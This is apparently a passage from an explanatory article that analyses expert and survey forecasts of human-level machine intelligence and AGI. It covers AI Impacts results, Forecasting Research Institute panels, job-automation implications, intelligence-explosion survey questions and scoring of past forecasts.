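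Forecasts of what a panel will agree on are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert estimates that 23 percent of panellists will say in 2030 that the world most closely matches a scenario of rapid progress. The Institute first presented such results as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and changed this after a critic pointed out the error. A forecaster could be certain that rapid progress will happen and still expect only 23 percent of the panel to recognise it. For AGI, the panel might take several years to agree that a system meets the definition, so a forecast of when they will agree would give a later year than a forecast of AGI itself.

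The panel's experts have also tended to underestimate AI on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to score 14 percent on hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of them soon after the survey closed. In the 2026 round, experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey ended. These mistakes are a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because someone can underestimate progress on programming tests and still be right about how long AI will take to master every desk job.

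People who build explicit models of AI progress often give much earlier dates. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. His group's standard is at least as demanding as the panel's in most ways, except that it doesn't limit the cost. So an easier definition can't explain most of the 20-year difference between his median and that of the panel's experts. He and the experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, including how much it will speed up its own development.

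Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power give central estimates in the 2030s. A model that extends recent growth in computing power will give an early date unless its author adds a reason for that growth to slow, while a survey respondent can answer from a general sense that things take longer than people expect. The definition plays a larger part in Metaculus forecasts, because the site's AGI questions depend on particular tests, so an early date there doesn't necessarily conflict with a late one for HLMI.

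The Cybernews poll of October 2026 used the loosest definition and gave the earliest date. Playtech reports that 46.6 percent of the 103 researchers thought AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, and another 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031. Respondents chose a single period and didn't say how sure they were, so this isn't the same kind of 50 percent forecast as the others. Most of them presumably also knew of systems far better than any that existed when AI Impacts ran its surveys.

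The following table gives the 50 percent year for each forecast, except where the last column says otherwise.

| Event | Respondents | Date asked | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| HLMI | Only those who named years | October 2023 | 2040 |
| HLMI | Only those who gave probabilities | October 2023 | 2057 |
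| FAOL | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined | The same researchers, reanalysed by Adamczewski | October 2023 | 2073 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| FAOL | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Panel agrees that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel agrees that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
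| AGI, at the level of the best professionals | Kokotajlo | January 2026 | 2030 |
| AGI, at the level of a well-trained person | 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll | October 2026 | 2029–2031, median respondent's choice |

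## What a 50 percent chance by 2047 does and does not imply

People usually quote the 2047 forecast to answer a different question, such as when AGI will arrive, when jobs will disappear or how soon superintelligence might follow. The survey responses support some of these uses and contradict others.

### "AGI will arrive in 2047"

The respondents gave dates for HLMI, not AGI. Their answers tell us about AGI only if reaching HLMI would also mean reaching AGI. Where it would, AGI can't come later than HLMI, so a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a probability by every year t:

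P(AGI by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

If a forecaster's 50 percent year for HLMI is 2047, her 50 percent year for AGI should be 2047 or earlier, as long as reaching HLMI would also count as reaching AGI under the definition she uses.

| Definition | What could still be missing when machines reach HLMI |
|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI Charter | Nothing |
| AGI, OpenAI–Microsoft contract of 2019 | A single system that does all the work |
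| AGI, Levels of AGI (Competent) | A single system that does all the work |
| AGI, Greenblatt's standard | Equality with the best professionals, if "human workers" means ordinary ones |
| AGI, ARC Prize | The ability to learn as efficiently as people |
| ASI, Levels of AGI (top level) | A single system, and possibly a lead over the best people |
| ASI, Bostrom's 2014 definition | A wide margin over people |

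Unaided machines that do every task better than workers would easily meet the Charter's definition. Several other definitions require one general system, whereas a thousand specialised machines could together count as HLMI. This difference probably matters little in practice, because building a separate machine for every task in the economy would be strange, and "every task" arguably includes learning a new job.

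HLMI is also close to some definitions of superintelligence, since a machine that beats the best worker at every task is already superhuman. But superintelligence could come first. Bostrom's definition covers only thinking, not cost or physical ability, so a system that far outperformed every scientist but was very expensive to run and couldn't do physical tasks would be a superintelligence without being HLMI.

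The survey doesn't show how much earlier than 2047 respondents would have put a weaker form of AGI. Someone could, for example, expect machines to master desk work by 2032 but house wiring only by 2047. One result hints that many respondents expected a gap of this kind. Grace and colleagues found that 81 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics, yet the average chance of HLMI by then was below 50 percent.

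The reasoning above assumes consistent forecasters, but these respondents weren't consistent as a group. HLMI would also bring the full automation of labor, yet respondents asked about full automation gave a date 69 years later. If the survey had asked about AGI, the answer might also have been later than 2047.

Two groups of forecasters can also seem to disagree more than they do if one is forecasting something easier. Sarma and colleagues list the survey's 2047 date alongside earlier dates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power, although their definition of AGI covers only most economically valuable work. The AI researchers in the survey were forecasting something harder, so their later date does not by itself show that they are more sceptical than the markets.

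### "Not before 2047"

The average curve reaches 10 percent in 2027. Adamczewski's recalculation, which also reaches 50 percent in 2047, gives two more points. Together, these points divide the probability as follows.

| When HLMI becomes feasible | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2027 | 10% |
| 2028–2031 | 10% |
| 2032–2047 | 30% |
| 2048–2110 | 30% |
| After 2110, or never | 20% |

A fifth of the probability falls before 2032. If the curve keeps flattening, another 20 to 25 percent falls after 2100, including the possibility of never. The survey's gamma curves can't give a separate figure for "never".

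The 2047 date also changes as time passes. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the 10 percent assigned to the years up to then is gone, and the remaining 90 percent has to be scaled up to 100. The chance by 2047 becomes

(50 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 40 ÷ 90, or about 44 percent.

The 50 percent year then moves to somewhere between 2050 and 2057. If HLMI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, the chance by 2047 falls to 30 ÷ 80, or about 38 percent.

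This calculation gives less weight to the people who expected HLMI soonest, because it counts HLMI's failure to arrive as evidence against their forecasts. Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three invented respondents whose average reached 50 percent in 2047, gave probabilities of 45, 8 and 1 percent for HLMI by 2030. If 2030 passes without HLMI, the average curve gives a 39 percent chance by 2047. But if each of them updates their own forecast in the same way, Ana says 82 percent, Ben 40 and Chloe 14, which average 45. The average curve gives a lower figure because it reduces Ana's weight. If AI Impacts asked the same 1,714 people again at the start of 2028, and they had learned nothing except that HLMI hadn't arrived, their average for 2047 would probably be between 44 and 50 percent.

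By 2028, researchers would also have learned many other things. HLMI didn't arrive between October 2023 and December 2024, which on its own should have pushed the forecast date slightly later. Yet the next round of the survey gave 2042, evidently because news about what AI could do outweighed another year without HLMI. The 44 percent figure is therefore calculated correctly from the 2023 forecast, but it is a poor prediction of what researchers will think in 2028.

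### "The jobs will be gone"

HLMI is about what machines could do, whether or not they are in use. Headlines can obscure this distinction when they describe human-level intelligence "arriving" by 2047, as PYMNTS did, because "arriving" suggests use. Sarma and colleagues, though specialists, mistakenly took the survey's FAOL estimate to require deployment, although their report elsewhere treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three separate stages.

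Machines that are better and cheaper than human workers would give employers a strong reason to adopt them, perhaps faster than they adopted earlier technologies. But to replace manual workers, factories would first have to build the robots. If a country has 60 million manual workers and its factories can build 4 million robots a year, each able to replace one person, replacing them all would take 15 years, even if every employer wanted to. Robots that build robot factories could shorten this, while unions, regulators and customers loyal to human workers could lengthen it.

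Some human work could survive full adoption. HLMI could exist while people still insisted on human jurors, because the definition excludes work for which people insist on a human. The question also didn't specify whose pay to use when comparing costs. If a machine drafts a contract for $50 and a lawyer charges $500, the machine is cheaper. The lawyer could cut her price to $40 and keep clients who don't mind a slightly worse contract, though she might not be able to live on the income.

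The survey also suggests that respondents weren't mainly worried about the end of work. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Ranked by how many chose "extreme concern", false information, such as deepfakes, came first. A world in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless came ninth, and one in which it leaves them struggling to find meaning came last. The ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, so they don't show that respondents expected most jobs to survive until 2053. But they make it harder to present the 2047 forecast as a warning about unemployment.

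Large job losses could also come long before HLMI. A machine that did 95 percent of every job would fall short of the definition but could still put many people out of work. People could therefore lose their jobs to AI before or after 2047.

### "Superintelligence will follow immediately"

The survey asked about this directly. Each respondent who reached this part received one of three questions. Two of them asked people to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and say what would happen next. AI Impacts reproduces the wording of all three.

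| Event | Median chance within 2 years of HLMI | Median chance within 30 years | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% | 298 |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% | 282 |

The longer period is sometimes given as 20 years. The text of the 2024 preprint gives that figure for the question about vastly better machines, but the preprint's table, the question itself and the journal version all give 30.

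The remaining question described an argument, much like Good's, that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and could make it more than ten times as fast within five years. Respondents said how likely they thought the argument was to be broadly correct.

| Answer | Share of 299 people |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
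| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median answer was "about even chance", but only narrowly, because 47 percent of respondents chose one of the two lower answers. If opinions were spread evenly within each band, the median would be about 43 percent. More people thought the argument was probably wrong than probably right. Grace and colleagues reasonably conclude that the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight. The chart in the journal version prints the percentages in reverse order, so "quite likely" appears as 0 to 20 percent.

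A typical respondent therefore expected a delay of more than two years between HLMI and machines vastly better than humans. Multiplying the survey's figures gives about a 5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.1) that HLMI arrives by 2047 and vastly better machines follow within two years. If the limit is thirty years after HLMI instead of two, the chance is about 30 percent (0.5 × 0.6). These estimates are loose because different people answered the questions and one of the survey's figures is an average while the others are medians. People who expect HLMI early may also expect faster progress after it, which would make both estimates too low.

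The 60 percent figure isn't quite a forecast of superintelligence either. In the question, "vastly better" meant "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that did every job as well as a person for a thousandth of the price would therefore count as vastly better, though it would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence or most others.

A deeper problem with using these answers to judge Good's argument is that the questions cover only the period after HLMI. An intelligence explosion could begin as soon as AI can do AI research, which may happen while machines are still bad at manual jobs such as plumbing. If progress had already become ten times as fast by the time machines mastered the last manual job, a further tenfold increase in the next two years would be unlikely, so someone who firmly expected an explosion before HLMI could reasonably answer 5 percent.

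Respondents may not have thought about the order of events in this way. In the survey's ranking of milestones by date, the job of AI researcher becomes automatable after HLMI, which makes no sense if HLMI includes every task an AI researcher does. This is another case of people giving later dates when asked about occupations, and it means the survey doesn't contain a coherent account of how automated AI research would lead to HLMI and then to superintelligence.

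The median answers have not changed since 2016, except that the estimated chance of vastly better machines within thirty years rose from 50 to 60 percent by 2022. This stability could mean that researchers have settled views about what follows HLMI, or that they have no settled view and are giving round numbers such as 10, 20 and 80 percent.

### "The experts know"

Grace and colleagues note in the preprint that specialists have often forecast poorly in their own subjects, and that AI researchers have no known talent for forecasting. Because the respondents' answers differ so widely, most of them must be far from the truth. The average of many poor guesses can still be quite accurate if some are too early and others too late, but not if everyone makes the same mistake.

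Some of the survey's forecasts for single tasks can now be checked because the predicted dates have passed. In February 2023, Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts for 32 tasks from the 2016 round. He used the median answers of people who had named the years by which a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could achieve it within a year, so he looked at what the experts had expected within five and a half years of the survey.

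By Levermore's count, AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks, including transcribing speech as well as people do, writing simple Python code and winning at poker. The experts' probabilities implied about nine. Judging the tasks involved some guesswork, and Levermore's 90 percent range for the true number was 7 to 15.

He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

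(1 ÷ n) × Σ (p − o)²,

where n is the number of tasks, p is the probability given to each one, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and saying 50 percent every time gives 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures), and if they had expected everything 1.5 times as soon, 0.29. So they don't seem to have been much too optimistic or pessimistic overall.

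The experts were less successful at predicting which tasks would happen. Of the eight tasks they gave at least an even chance, four had happened, compared with six of the other 24. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31. But giving every task a 31 percent chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts. Levermore rounded the forecasts to 10, 50 or 90 percent, which could have hidden some skill, but drawing straight lines between the experts' points instead gives about 0.22. Nobody in 2016 could have known that 31 percent was the right number, though, and getting the total about right was an achievement. Text and code advanced faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly.

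Scoring the forecasts again would be far more informative. For 28 of the 32 tasks, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of success by a date within ten years of the survey, and all those dates had passed by the end of 2026.

The 2023 forecasts for 39 tasks are harder to judge, because most of the 50 percent dates fall between now and 2033. Several tasks had a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a website that takes payments and fine-tuning a language model without human help. Today's coding agents can probably do both, and if so, those forecasts were a little late.

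The tasks that respondents expected to take longest would be better evidence about the 2047 forecast, but their dates are further off. Grace and colleagues report an even chance that AI will be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22, and solve a famous open problem within 27, the longest wait on the list. Checking these forecasts in 2033 could show that AI had achieved some of the tasks early, but it couldn't yet show that any were late.

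### What a short record can show

Other people's forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025 help show how much a good short-term record is worth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. They were mostly early in their careers and had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected HLMI, as defined in the AI Impacts survey, by 2030.

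| Measure | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
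| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests, although the FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24 percent by the time some of them answered. They did much worse on effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. An out-of-date starting figure caused part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI estimates that even with a correct figure they would have forecast about $19 billion at most.

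People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate at predicting benchmark results. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI if they disagree about how much the tests matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that advanced AI is several decades away. Checking their benchmark predictions wouldn't show which of them is right about HLMI.

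The same limit applies to the 2016 scores. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over several decades. Even if the researchers' sense of pace is right to within a factor of 1.5, the possible error in years grows with the length of the forecast. A forecast of 24 years could mean anything from 16 to 36, which puts the 50 percent year between 2039 and 2059. HLMI also depends on when machines master the last task, so forecasters can be right about how many tasks machines will master by a given date and still be badly wrong about when HLMI will arrive.

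Forecasts for the next few years can at least test people's views about the steps toward HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more, with an 80 percent success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If AI reaches that success rate in 2028, the public's forecast will look much too late, and people who share the public's general view of AI progress will have reason to forecast an earlier date for HLMI. How much earlier will depend on how much more progress they think AI needs to get from eight-hour software tasks to every task that people do.
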